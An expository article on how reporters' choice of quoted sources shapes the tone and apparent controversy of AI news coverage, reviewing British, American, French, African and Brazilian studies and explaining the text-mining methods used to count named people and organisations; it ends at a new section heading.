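# How the choice of quoted experts affects the tone of AI news, and whether expert sources reduce controversy

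## What sources do in a news story, and the three claims about AI coverage

News articles about artificial intelligence (AI) consist largely of what other people have told reporters. Reporters can seldom test the accuracy of a diagnostic program or the safety of a chatbot on their own, so they ask company executives, university researchers, officials, campaigners or users, and print some of what they say. These sources differ in employer, in what they stand to gain and in what they think of the technology. Since the late 2010s, journalism researchers have asked whether the reporter's choice of sources makes coverage more hopeful, whether it favours somebody's interests in disputed questions, and whether it can keep a dispute out of the news altogether.

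### Sources, mentions and experts

Journalists call anyone or anything that gives them information a source. The textbook chapter *News Sources* includes documents and datasets, and adds that people whom an article never quotes may still influence how the reporter thinks about an event. An executive who briefs a reporter in private is one such source. Nobody can identify that executive from the article, so research on published news needs to define a source more narrowly, as a person or organisation whose statements the article quotes or reports.

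News stories report statements in two ways. Direct quotation gives the speaker's own words: "This program will save lives," said the company's founder. Reported speech gives the content in the reporter's words: the founder said that the program would save lives. Both sentences make the founder a source. The sentence "The hospital bought the program from the founder's company" contains only a mention, because it attributes no statement to anyone. A mention is any appearance of a name in an article, whether or not the article quotes the person or organization named.

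Similar studies can differ in whether they count the people who speak in the news or the people who are named in it. Morani, Cushion and colleagues (2022), in *Expert voices in the news reporting of the coronavirus pandemic*, counted people speaking directly in British television bulletins and found 2,300 of them in 1,259 news items. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 factsheet from a journalism research centre at Oxford, counted how often the names of 300 much-cited AI academics appeared in British and American news. An academic named in twenty articles but quoted in none would score twenty in the Oxford count and zero in a count of speakers.

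Sources in a news story give examples and anecdotes, give testimony, provide context and evaluate claims, according to the Reuters Institute. Reporters most often want experts to evaluate claims, but there is no agreed test for who qualifies as an expert. Morani and colleagues describe experts in the news as people whom others perceive to have neutral, factual knowledge, and that perception matters as much as the knowledge. Michael Hoyt, speaking as executive editor of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, says in CUNY's teaching material *The importance of building credible and diverse expert sources* that newspapers generally have no policy on whom they call an expert: "it's really a judgement call." The textbook chapter *Sources, Expertise, and the Source Mix* treats expertise as dependent on the question at hand and includes lived experience. On that view, a patient may be an expert on what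 it is like to receive a machine's diagnosis, but not on how often the machine is right.

Danish figures suggest that reporters use the word "expert" loosely. Johansen and Johansen (2022), in *Ekspertkilder i landsdækkende danske dagblade*, examined four weeks of the country's three largest national dailies. Almost half of the expert sources were privately employed people who were not researchers. Of the researchers, 86 percent commented on current events or other people's research, and 14 percent on their own. So "expert" is partly a role that reporters assign. Laursen and Trapp (2021), in *Experts or advocates*, study how journalists cast interest groups, think tanks and university researchers as experts or advocates. The chief scientist of an AI company could fill both roles in a single interview, explaining how a model works and then arguing against a law that would restrict it. If the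 article introduces the scientist only as an expert, readers aren't told that the scientist has switched to advocacy.

### One hospital story, told three ways

Suppose a hospital has tried an AI program that helps radiologists look for lung cancer on chest scans. The trial covered 10,000 scans, of which 100 showed cancer. Radiologists found 88 of the cancers on their own and 92 with the program's help. The program also flagged 400 healthy scans as suspicious. The hospital did not tell patients that software was examining their scans.

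A reporter who calls the developer's chief executive gets a story about detection. The executive says that four people whose tumours would have been missed are now in treatment, and that every hospital in the country could have the program within a year.

A lung specialist at another institution, with no tie to the developer, first points out that there were a hundred false alarms for each additional cancer found, and that each one frightened a patient and perhaps led to another scan. He adds that all the results come from a single hospital.

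The spokeswoman for a patient group does not dispute these numbers. She wants to know why nobody asked the patients, and who will be responsible if the program and the radiologist both miss a tumour.

All three articles could include every fact about the trial, without error, and still differ in which fact the headline carries and what the rest of the article seems to be about. This is called framing, the selection and emphasis by which an article presents an issue as being about one thing rather than another. The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted on the course page *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, defines it as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. When the source is the executive, the problem is missed cancers and the remedy is to buy the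 program, whereas the patient group presents the problem as secrecy and the remedy as a rule about consent. De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that no single definition of framing is generally accepted, and they adopt one in which the frame suggests "what the controversy is about". Two studies of "frames" may therefore have coded quite different features of the text.

Tone, which some researchers call valence framing, is the balance of benefits and costs in an article. The executive's version is benefit-dominant, meaning that benefits outweigh costs, and the patient group's version is cost-dominant. The clinician's version could be either, depending on how much room the reporter gives to the four extra cancers. Tone is different from framing, because the same frame can be used in a positive or a negative article. An article about consent might have been full of praise if the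 hospital had asked its patients first. A source's role doesn't determine what they will say either. Some independent clinicians are enthusiasts, and some patient groups campaign for faster access to new technology.

Controversy means open public disagreement about a technology's merits, risks or control. If a hospital buys an AI tool and a clinician and a patient group object, an article that quotes them alongside an executive from the company selling the tool shows the disagreement. An article that quotes only the executive leaves it out, even though the objections remain. Adding a second source does not necessarily change this, since that source could be the hospital manager who signed the contract and also supports the tool.

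### The three claims and their origin

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, set out three claims about sources in the background section of a study of topics and names in Brazilian coverage:

1. The sources that articles quote influence the optimistic tone of AI news (the tone claim).
2. Experts tend to frame controversial AI topics in favour of the institutions for which they speak (the institution claim).
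3. By often listening to experts who support AI, Canadian media make the future of the field look less controversial (the controversy claim).

Hernandes and Corsi's Brazilian study repeats the three claims from earlier research and offers no new evidence for them. For the tone claim, they cite *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, an article on British news by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2022). For the other two, they cite a 2023 article on Canadian news by Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge. Their own study counts how often names occur, and the most frequent name is ChatGPT, a product. Such a count cannot separate the people who spoke from the people, companies and products that others spoke about. Hernandes and Corsi also did not compare the tone of articles with different sources.

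The British article and the summary also differ on whether news outlets or their sources have the influence. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen used critical discourse analysis, a close interpretive reading of how texts build up assumptions. They identified two techniques that outlets use to shape expectations about AI, choosing sources and offering comparisons. They argued that outlets use these to create the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can solve nearly any problem. Sources are one of the outlets' tools in this account, whereas the summary attributes the influence to the sources themselves. The difference matters when an editor wants a hopeful story and picks a hopeful professor to quote. A different professor would not have changed the story, because the editor would have kept calling professors until one agreed to give a hopeful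 view.

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews British and Canadian research and finds that both point to coverage led by industry, with few critical voices. These studies may not reflect current coverage because, as Nielsen notes, they generally predate the surge of reporting on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images on request.

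### What "less controversy" can mean

The controversy claim sounds like one statement and can be read as three, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

On one reading, news organisations report fewer disputes, so that some disagreements about AI get no articles, or far fewer than their importance would suggest. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, describe something close to this in eight months of coverage by six British outlets. Articles often asserted that AI would be influential, with little acknowledgement of ongoing debates about its effects. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), journalists and commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best answer to the problems it was supposed to solve, which ranged from cancer to coffee delivery.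 The sociologist Herbert Gans, who spent years observing American newsrooms in the 1960s and 1970s, suggested why disputes might go unreported. As Reese summarises him in *Managing the symbolic arena*, journalists who leave out less powerful people avoid the pressure that would follow from including views likely to provoke dissent.

On another reading, news outlets report the disputes, but each story contains less disagreement. A newspaper could publish ten articles in a year about a contested police trial of facial recognition and quote only the police in every one. A count of articles on disputed topics would make that newspaper look argumentative. To detect the lack of disagreement, a researcher has to check whether any source contradicts another within each article. Quoting experts can increase or reduce that disagreement. Macmillan's textbook passage *Relying on Experts* describes journalists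 who set one expert's quotes against another's rebuttals to create conflict. A reporter who gives a well-supported view and a discredited one equal standing misleads readers about the state of the evidence, so more disagreement does not always make reporting better.

The remaining possibility is that expert sources reduce disagreement among readers. Researchers have to ask readers to test this, because a calm article does not necessarily calm its audience. *News Sources* notes that readers may think a quoted source knows more than the journalist, but may also see the source as self-interested, especially if they already distrust people of that sort. Trusting News' *Diversify who you frame as an 'expert'* warns newsrooms not to expect the public to share their trust in the people they label experts. Readers may also have mixed feelings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of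 research on public attitudes, describes a 2021 survey experiment by Bingaman and colleagues in the United States, in which the use of AI news could generate trust and fear at the same time.

The sentence in Hernandes and Corsi is about how coverage represents the future of AI, including the number of disputes reported and the disagreement within stories. It is not about readers, and evidence about newspapers cannot support a claim about them.

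### Correlation between sources and tone, and effects of sources on tone

Suppose a researcher collects a thousand articles and finds that those quoting company executives are more optimistic than the rest. This correlation is weaker than the tone claim, which is that quoting the executives made the articles more optimistic.

The tone a journalist wants could instead determine the choice of source. Macmillan also describes journalists who use expert quotes merely to back up an angle they want to present. Or the event being covered could determine both. A product launch gives a reporter good news and an executive who is eager to talk, and the article might have been just as positive without her quotes.

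An article's region and topic can also affect its tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to rate articles from twelve English-language news organisations as negative, neutral or positive. Its statistical model estimated a 33.1 percent chance of a negative rating for North American articles about AI, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent for those from China, India and the Middle East. The figure for North American articles on other subjects was even higher, at 40.8 percent, so much of the negativity was common to North American news in general. Within that region, coverage of AI in health care was more positive than coverage of AI in politics. A study that found more critics and a more negative tone in American articles than in Indian ones might therefore attribute to the critics a tone that was typical of American news. Similarly, a study that mixed stories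 about hospitals and elections could attribute a positive tone to the doctors quoted when it came from the topic.

Measuring tone is also difficult because coders usually judge an article as a whole, including quotations. If the executive's praise takes up a third of the text, the article scores as more positive partly because it contains that praise. This effect is rather trivial. A more interesting possibility is that quoting her also changes the headline, the facts the reporter selects, and the objections the reporter leaves out. Separating the two effects requires measuring the reporter's own text apart from the quotations. Isolating the source's influence also requires comparing articles that use different sources but cover the same event in the same outlet.

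The direction of causation is also unclear for the institution claim. An AI company's scientist may speak well of AI because of the employer, or may have joined the company because they were already enthusiastic about AI. The Reuters Institute faced a similar question when it found that academics with industry ties got far more mentions in the news than their colleagues. Company press offices might have gotten them the attention. But technology companies were also hiring prominent academics, so the attention might have come before the industry ties.

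## Who is quoted in AI news, and how reporters come to choose them

### Counts of sources and authors

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets and reported in a 2018 factsheet that a third of the sources came from industry. They counted unique sources, which normally means counting each person or organisation once, however many articles quote them. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Reuters Institute's press release on the study, and industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one. The Reuters Institute noted a year later that academics made up about 17 percent of sources.

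Companies had an even larger role in deciding what the articles were about. Nearly 60 percent of articles had an industry product, announcement or initiative as their peg, the event that gives a reporter a reason to publish now. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Industry's share of sources may have been so much lower than its share of pegs because reporters went outside the company for comment on many of these announcements, or because they quoted the same few executives repeatedly, which would keep the number of unique sources down. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who could count as at most one unique source.

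The corresponding figure for *The New York Times* is much higher. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted and 61 percent of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. According to Barakat's full report, *Selective Perspectives*, civil society organisations, such as campaign groups and charities, accounted for 6 percent of the people quoted and 3.5 percent of those mentioned. Everyone else, including officials and academics, made up the remaining 27 percent of the people quoted and 35.5 percent of those mentioned.

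Barakat's sample covers only three months of one newspaper, and the article does not give the number of stories. If the sample was small, a few long-running company stories could have changed the percentages considerably. A study of one newspaper also cannot establish that the findings hold for other mainstream outlets, though Barakat suggests they probably do.

Barakat also notes that the *Times* tended to call industry employees "AI experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat thinks the word "outside" lowers the professor's standing. It could equally raise it, because reporters also use the word for someone with no stake in the product. A more convincing example is an article in which unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warn about jobs, disinformation and elections. Readers cannot look these sources up, and a count of named individuals would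 miss them.

Researchers studying French news used software to extract the people and organisations named in 13,795 articles, published by nine national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022, and mapped which names often appeared together. Between 2016 and 2019, there were four main clusters: large technology companies and their leaders, French and European politicians and institutions, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. A much smaller cluster contained a trade union, the Communist Party, the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité* and the national ethics committee. The map is based on mentions, so it does not show who was quoted. Half of the articles came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, which may partly explain why companies are so prominent.

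In *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025) identified who wrote 724 articles that appeared in online publications in 26 African countries between June 2022 and December 2023. The French news agency AFP wrote 15 percent of them, and Research Snipers, a technology news provider, wrote 13 percent. Another 9 percent were press releases from companies and other organisations. African journalists, news entities and content creators contributed 29 percent, and researchers contributed 4 percent.

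Those percentages describe a sample that Nkoala and colleagues evened out between countries. South Africa and Nigeria accounted for 73 percent of the 7,699 articles with AI in the headline, so the researchers limited how many they took from the countries with the most articles. The initial sample included about 4 percent of the South African articles and all of those from Mali. A typical reader in Johannesburg or Lagos may have seen quite a different mix.

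Readers can sometimes infer a lot about an article's sources from who wrote it. When a website publishes a press release, the organisation that issued it has chosen every quotation. Readers can infer much less from an AFP byline. In March 2023, a Ghanaian site carried an AFP story headlined "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics", so in this case the foreign agency supplied African readers with critics.

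None of these counts measures whether the sources agreed with one another. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by Magalhães and Smit, who read coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* and found continual power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. This is compatible with Barakat's 67 percent, because people in the technology industry also fight each other. For example, Barakat describes the rivalry between the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI as a recurring storyline in the *Times*, and an article on it could quote only industry sources and still be full of disagreement. But people who wanted to resist the way companies were introducing AI would disagree with both companies, and Magalhães thinks that newspapers presented AI as inevitable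 and should have given these people more space.

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

The British 33 percent and the American 67 percent may not count the same thing, so comparing them can't show that industry's share of AI news doubled in six years.

Industry's share of the voices in AI news depends on what is counted. Suppose ten articles about one company each quote the chief executive and a different professor. Industry then accounts for 9 percent of the unique sources (one executive and ten professors), but 50 percent if every appearance counts separately. The share of articles with an industry source is 100 percent, and if staff reporters wrote all ten, none of the writers come from industry.

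People who know the research well can confuse the share of sources with the share of articles. In the British study, 33 percent of unique sources came from industry, but the Reuters Institute's press release described 33 percent of articles as "based on industry sources". Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, later gave the figure correctly.

The categories also differ. "Industry" in the British study could include a running-shoe maker, while Barakat's category is commercial technology. A professor who also works for Google could be counted under academia or industry, and the Reuters Institute found that many of the academics most often named in AI news have such industry ties.

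The choice of articles also affects which sources are counted. Nkoala and colleagues required AI in the headline, which excludes a story about policing that first mentions facial recognition in the ninth paragraph. Such a story would probably have quoted police officers and lawyers. The dates matter too, because the British count precedes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Barakat's follows it. Newer research does not show how sourcing changed between the two. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) coded 208 articles from a single year of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, but identifying a trend requires applying the same method to the same outlets in several years.

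There is also no correct share for each type of source to compare the figures with. Most people would expect a report on a company's quarterly results to quote the company, but would be surprised if a report on a court ruling against it quoted nobody else. The British, American and French studies share a rough pattern rather than a ranking. In each, companies are prominent among the people who speak or the names that appear, while campaigners and unions are not.

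### From announcement to quotation

Evidence on how reporters choose these sources comes mostly from interviews. The Reuters Institute talked to technology journalists in Britain for its 2019 factsheet. *From Hype to Reality*, written by Fermiano and Goerg for the Pulitzer Center, an organisation that supports reporting on AI, draws on interviews with 12 specialists and a survey of 90 journalists in 32 countries, conducted between June and September 2024. Most of the specialists were sceptical or critical of AI. The journalists had volunteered, and only half had ever written about AI. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how reporters choose sources than of how common each practice is.

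The process often begins when a company has something to announce. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (2026), the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that companies constantly introduce models, products and features that generate coverage. Felix Simon, who researches AI and the news, told the same outlet that reporting concentrates on big model releases and underestimates the effects that AI already has. He has also noticed a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. This is an expert's impression, but it fits the British finding about pegs from eight years earlier.

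Reporters at a company's product announcement can easily quote the founder and engineers, who are there too. As one specialist told Fermiano and Goerg, "the journalist is already in the company's conference". A legal scholar with views on the product is probably elsewhere, discussing them with students and colleagues. Reporters have access to different people at other events. When Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, the newspaper *Libération* quoted local politicians who were worried about surveillance.

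An editor then assigns the story to a desk. Nkoala and colleagues found 36 percent of their African articles in technology sections, 24 percent in general news and 19 percent in business, but these figures are approximate because their published shares add up to more than 100 percent. The desk matters because a business reporter is likely to know investors and analysts, and a courts reporter to know lawyers. The outlet's politics may matter too. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. A reporter covering biased hiring software has reason to look for a rejected applicant, but a reporter covering competition with China has little reason to do so.

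Many reporters who cover AI are not specialists. The Reuters Institute cites earlier research in which elite and institutional sources gained influence as generalists took over more science and technology reporting. In Fermiano and Goerg's survey, 51 percent of journalists named a lack of understanding of basic AI concepts as one of the main barriers to in-depth reporting in their region. Reporters who cannot judge a computer scientist's work may have to rely on a job title that is easy to recognise, such as a senior post at a famous company.

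Deadlines further limit the search for sources. Porto says that being even a day late can harm a story, and some of the Reuters Institute's interviewees at tabloids and online outlets also had to meet traffic targets. Finding a new source takes time, and that source may have nothing quotable to say. Reporters who cover a product on launch day also unintentionally favour the company, because its staff have used the product for months while independent testers and ordinary customers have barely seen it. Testers and customers could later say whether the product worked, but Porto thinks reporters have often moved on to the next release by then.

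Haste also affects the choice of critics. One of Fermiano and Goerg's specialists described calls from journalists who knew they were supposed to worry about some technology but hadn't had time to find out why. The specialist paraphrased their request as "Can you just quickly tell me why this thing is bad?" Quoting a critic in this way doesn't make the article any better researched.

Press officers make the company's side easy to report. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Some admitted to reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". When five newspapers quote the same executive, the quotations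 may therefore all come from one interview or a press release. Hernandes and Corsi also link lack of time to stories that repeat claims from public relations material. Universities have press offices too, but many cannot match companies' spending.

In the Pulitzer Center survey, however, only 31 percent of the journalists named technology-industry public relations as a main source of information on AI, about the same as reports from non-governmental organisations (32 percent) and well below academic journals (49 percent). But journalists do not necessarily quote the people whose work they read, and the source they named most often was news sites (63 percent), which can repeat press releases.

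Reporters have little reason to keep looking once they find someone who answers the phone and explains things clearly. A British journalist told the Reuters Institute that this was typical, particularly in broadcasting, and that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you stay with that person, perhaps for too long. This habit can concentrate coverage on a few people. In the institute's count of 300 much-cited academics, half in Britain and half in the United States, the ten most-mentioned had 76.9 percent of the British mentions and 70 percent of the American ones. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions at all.

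Academic standing does not explain the difference, since the institute found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions. The difference comes partly from academics' willingness to talk to reporters. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, said he had come to see commentary on AI as part of his role, and Kate Devlin of King's College London said she spoke publicly to correct misconceptions. Other researchers hesitate to talk to reporters, and the reuse of quotations then widens the gap. At least one British outlet has tried to stop relying on the same sources by recording their gender, because, as a journalist there said, "you always end up going back to certain people".

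Some reporters now begin their research by asking an AI system, which adds another point at which possible sources can drop out. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) includes four small research tasks given to GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 on 31 October 2026. Two tasks compared an open question with the same question plus a link to a source. The other two checked whether the systems could reach particular material on online platforms. The cases illustrate how a source can go undiscovered or remain inaccessible, but the researchers do not estimate how often this happens. The cases also do not show whether AI systems will widen the range of people reporters call or send more reporters to the same few professors.

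### The case for quoting developers

Reporters also have good reasons to call the company. Its developers know the system best, and only its staff can answer many questions, such as what data went into a model, what the internal tests found and why the release was late. In Fermiano and Goerg's survey, 34 percent of journalists named difficulty getting access to data or sources as a barrier. Their specialists considered it nearly impossible to verify developers' claims independently. That is too strong for a chatbot that anyone can test, but it is close to the truth for training data and unreleased models.

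What company leaders say can also be news itself. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, points out in the Straight Arrow article that some of the most prominent people in AI have told the public that their products would put most people out of work. Reporters have to ask the person who made a statement like that about it.

Developers can also tone down a story. Nielsen reports that computer scientists and technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage and its "killer robots". An engineer quoted as an industry source can remove some of the hype from an article by explaining why a warehouse robot cannot do what the headline suggests.

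These arguments are stronger for some questions than for others. The developer of the lung-scan program in the earlier hospital example is the best person to explain how the program marks a suspicious shadow. But whether the hospital should buy it depends on false alarms, costs and patients' wishes. The developer has no special knowledge of these and has a financial interest in the decision. When only the company can confirm a claim, the person confirming it also gains if readers believe it. A reporter can still print the claim, say whose it is and add that nobody outside the company has checked it.

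Technical knowledge is also a better reason to quote engineers than to quote the people reporters chose in 2018. Most of the industry sources in the British study were chief executives and other senior managers, whose job includes promoting the company. The Reuters Institute suggested that reporters could learn more about AI research by talking to a wider range of people, even within a single company.

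## Finding and counting the people and organisations named in news texts

A researcher can read fifty articles and write down every name, but with several thousand, most use software to find and count the names. They still have to make choices before and after the software runs, and each choice can move a company or a campaigner up or down the final list. Hernandes and Corsi describe their Brazilian study in enough detail for readers to follow each of these choices.

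### Collecting the articles

Hernandes and Corsi started from Media Cloud, a service that collects news from websites around the world. They picked 13 popular Brazilian outlets that regularly published on AI and had 21 publications between them. These included national newspapers, large news portals, a business site and two technology sites. The mix affects which names come up, because the technology sites drove the coverage of new products and published very little about AI in elections. A third technology site would probably have moved phone makers up the list and Brazil's electoral court down.

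The researchers searched for "inteligência artificial" in articles published between 1 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. To check whether one term was enough, they added "robots", "deep learning" and "machine learning" to a search of 167 Brazilian news sources, which added only 107 texts to the 15,307 already found. Those three terms made little difference, but the researchers did not test "facial recognition" or "algorithm", which a crime reporter may use without writing "artificial intelligence". Hernandes and Corsi conclude that Brazilian coverage overlooked surveillance, although a monitoring project had mapped 209 uses of facial recognition in policing and public security by April 2024. The search may have missed some articles about those uses because they lacked the search term.

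The search of the 13 outlets returned 7,514 texts. Media Cloud's collections overlap, so the researchers removed duplicate articles. They found another 25 near-duplicates with simhashing, which gives similar texts similar short codes. They also removed the shortest 1 percent of texts, because most of them only pointed readers to something else, such as a podcast.

Removing a copy is clearly right when a database has stored one article twice, but less clearly so when two newspapers print the same agency story. Counting that story once measures what journalists wrote, while counting it twice is closer to what readers saw. The choice would matter a great deal for the African coverage described earlier because it includes many AFP stories.

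### Keeping the articles that are about AI

An article about a bank's profits may mention AI once, in the last paragraph, and name twenty people who have nothing to do with it. To remove such articles, Hernandes and Corsi used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard score for how important a term is to a document. In its basic form, the score for a term *t* in an article *d* is:

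TF-IDF(*t*, *d*) = (occurrences of *t* in *d* ÷ words in *d*) × ln(*N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of articles in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. If a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles in a month and 50 of them contain "artificial intelligence", the second factor is ln(1,000 ÷ 50), or about 3.0. A 300-word article that uses the term six times then scores 0.02 × 3.0 = 0.06. A 900-word article that uses it once scores about 0.003.

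The second factor helps compare different terms because it gives little weight to words that appear everywhere. But Hernandes and Corsi scored only one term, so the factor was the same for every article. (It would be zero if every article in a collection contained the term, so most software uses a slightly altered formula.) Their filter in effect ranked articles by how densely they used the words "artificial intelligence". The researchers had first replaced the abbreviation "IA" with the full term, so articles that used the abbreviation were not ranked lower for it.

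The researchers kept articles that scored at or above the median, along with any that had AI in the title. After reading samples, they judged the median to be the lowest threshold that let through only texts in which AI was central. This left 3,560 articles. Half of 7,514 is 3,757, so the rest of the reduction must come from removing duplicates and other unwanted texts.

A median cut removes about half of any collection, even one in which every article is about AI, so a threshold that worked in Brazil may be wrong elsewhere. Density is also an imperfect guide to what an article is about. A long report that introduces "artificial intelligence" once and then writes "the system" or "the software" gets a low score and can pass the filter only through its headline. Investigations of a particular hiring or policing tool may well be written this way, so the filter can lose them, as the headline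 rule in the African study could.

### What the remaining articles were about

Hernandes and Corsi sorted the 3,560 articles by topic with two programs. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and an article as a mixture of topics. The researchers chose 19 topics because that number scored highest for coherence, a measure of how well the words in a topic fit together. They read the ten most representative articles for each topic, discarded four topics with hardly any articles and sorted the other 15 into four groups. The second program, BERTopic, uses a language model to represent each article as a list of numbers and then clusters articles with similar numbers. It produced 16 topics and a leftover category for articles it could not place with confidence.

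| Group | Articles, LDA | Share of grouped articles | Articles, BERTopic | Share of grouped articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and work | 1,574 | 44% | 556 | 22% |
| Society | 927 | 26% | 944 | 37% |
| Products | 818 | 23% | 647 | 25% |
| Culture | 223 | 6% | 402 | 16% |
| Outside the groups | 18 | – | 1,011 | – |

The researchers compared the two results using an Adjusted Rand Index. It checks whether both programs put each pair of articles together or both kept it apart, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 for identical sortings and about 0 for random ones. The Brazilian result was 0.4475, which Hernandes and Corsi call moderate agreement. The calculation excluded the articles in BERTopic's leftover category, more than a quarter of the total.

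They conclude that product launches and the use of AI at work dominate Brazilian coverage. The LDA results support this better than the BERTopic results. LDA put 1,089 articles into a single topic on work, whereas BERTopic put 266 there and made society the largest of the four groups. Many of the 1,011 leftover articles may be about work, which would bring the two results closer together. The topics also affect which names appear, because an article about a new phone has to name the manufacturer even if the reporter spoke to nobody there.

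### Recognising names and checking the result

Named-entity recognition software finds names in text and labels them by type. In the sentence "Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in San Francisco", it should label Sam Altman as a person, OpenAI as an organisation and San Francisco as a place. Most recognisers are neural networks trained on texts in which people marked the names by hand. They use a word's spelling and the words around it, so they can often label names that were not in the training texts. Hernandes and Corsi used spaCy, a free software library for processing language, with its large Portuguese model.

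Researchers test a recogniser by running it on articles in which people have already marked every name. A name that both the people and the program marked is a true positive. If only the program marked it, it is a false positive, and if only the people did, it is a false negative. Three measures follow from these counts:

- Precision = true positives ÷ all names the program marked
- Recall = true positives ÷ all names the people marked
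- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose people mark 100 names in a set of articles. The program marks 90, of which 81 are correct, so it makes 9 false positives and misses 19 names. Precision is 81 ÷ 90 = 0.90, recall is 81 ÷ 100 = 0.81, and F1 is about 0.85. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a program cannot get a high score by marking only a single obvious name or by marking every capitalised word.

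In *Radar de Parité*, Soumah, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately spaCy, with many corrections of their own, identified people in 54 articles from six French-language Canadian outlets. For people mentioned, precision was 96.4 percent, recall 88.7 percent and F1 92.4 percent. For people quoted, F1 was only 71.0 percent, because the program also had to link each statement to its speaker.

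Missing one person in nine had little effect on the balance between men and women, which was what the study wanted to measure. Women made up 27.3 percent of the people the system found and 26.5 percent of those the human annotator found. Shares stay roughly right when a program misses members of every group about equally often.

Software that finds names in text probably misses obscure people more often than famous ones. Soumah and colleagues found that spaCy never recognised some rarer names as people. In AI news, a recogniser with this weakness would find Elon Musk almost every time but could overlook the secretary of a local union. This would make coverage look more dominated by famous executives than it was. Hernandes and Corsi do not report a test on hand-labelled Brazilian articles, so readers cannot tell from their study how large this error was.

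Recognisers also work less well in some languages. Soumah and colleagues found recognition less reliable in French than in their earlier work on English. Russian adds a difficulty, because the ending of a person's name changes with its role in the sentence. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating Named Entity Recognition Models for Russian Cultural News Texts*, tested programs on 1,000 announcements of events in Saint Petersburg, which contained 5,611 names of people. SpaCy's Russian pipeline reached an F1 of 0.83.

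Some mistakes come from names inside other names. Levchenko gives the example of a street named after Dostoevsky, which a program may report as a mention of the novelist. In British AI news, a program could count the Alan Turing Institute as a mention of Turing himself, who died in 1954. Names that are also ordinary words can cause mistakes too. "Meta" is Portuguese for "goal", so a Brazilian headline that begins with it could be about the company or a sales target.

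### Merging the variants of a name

A recogniser returns names as they are written, and one person usually has several because reporters tend to give a full name once and then use the surname. The full name "Sam Altman" occurs 383 times in the Brazilian articles, but the count rose to 1,070 after Hernandes and Corsi merged it with "Altman". Without this step, the list would have shown OpenAI's chief executive as two people, with "Sam Altman" ranked just below the chip company Intel.

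Soumah and colleagues used simple rules to merge names within an article. They treated identical full names as one person and matched a surname on its own to whoever in the article had that surname. They treated full names with different first names as different people, which keeps Justin Trudeau apart from Sophie Grégoire Trudeau. These rules fail if an article calls both of them "Trudeau", but the researchers consider this rare because journalists try to avoid confusion. The surname rule is riskier across thousands of articles, because "Altman" in an article about films may be the director Robert Altman rather than Sam Altman.

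Abbreviations can cause a program to count one organisation as two, or two as one. "CMA" means the Competition and Markets Authority in a British story about Google, and the Canadian Medical Association in a story about diagnostic software in Toronto. Even if a recogniser correctly labels both as organisations, a program that matches names by spelling will count them as one.

A recogniser does not count pronouns and descriptions, such as "she", "the company" or "its founder", because they are not names. Coreference resolution software tries to link them to the right name, and Soumah and colleagues had to extend an existing program to do this in French. Researchers do not need this software to check whether OpenAI appears in an article. But if they add up all mentions without it, they will get a higher total from a newspaper that keeps repeating "OpenAI" than from one that writes "the company",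 even if both give OpenAI the same amount of space.

Companies are harder to merge than people, because there is no agreed unit to merge them into. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between AI organisations from over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other web documents. The model returned 15,406 different names. The researchers merged similar spellings, mapped DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini to Google, and applied several filters, including one that dropped names with fewer than three records, which left 4,520 names. They consider complete merging impossible, because some users will want to keep Google DeepMind and Google Cloud separate and others will not. Someone studying sources has good reason to keep them separate, because a DeepMind scientist and a Google Cloud salesman may say quite different things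 about AI.

### Classifying the names

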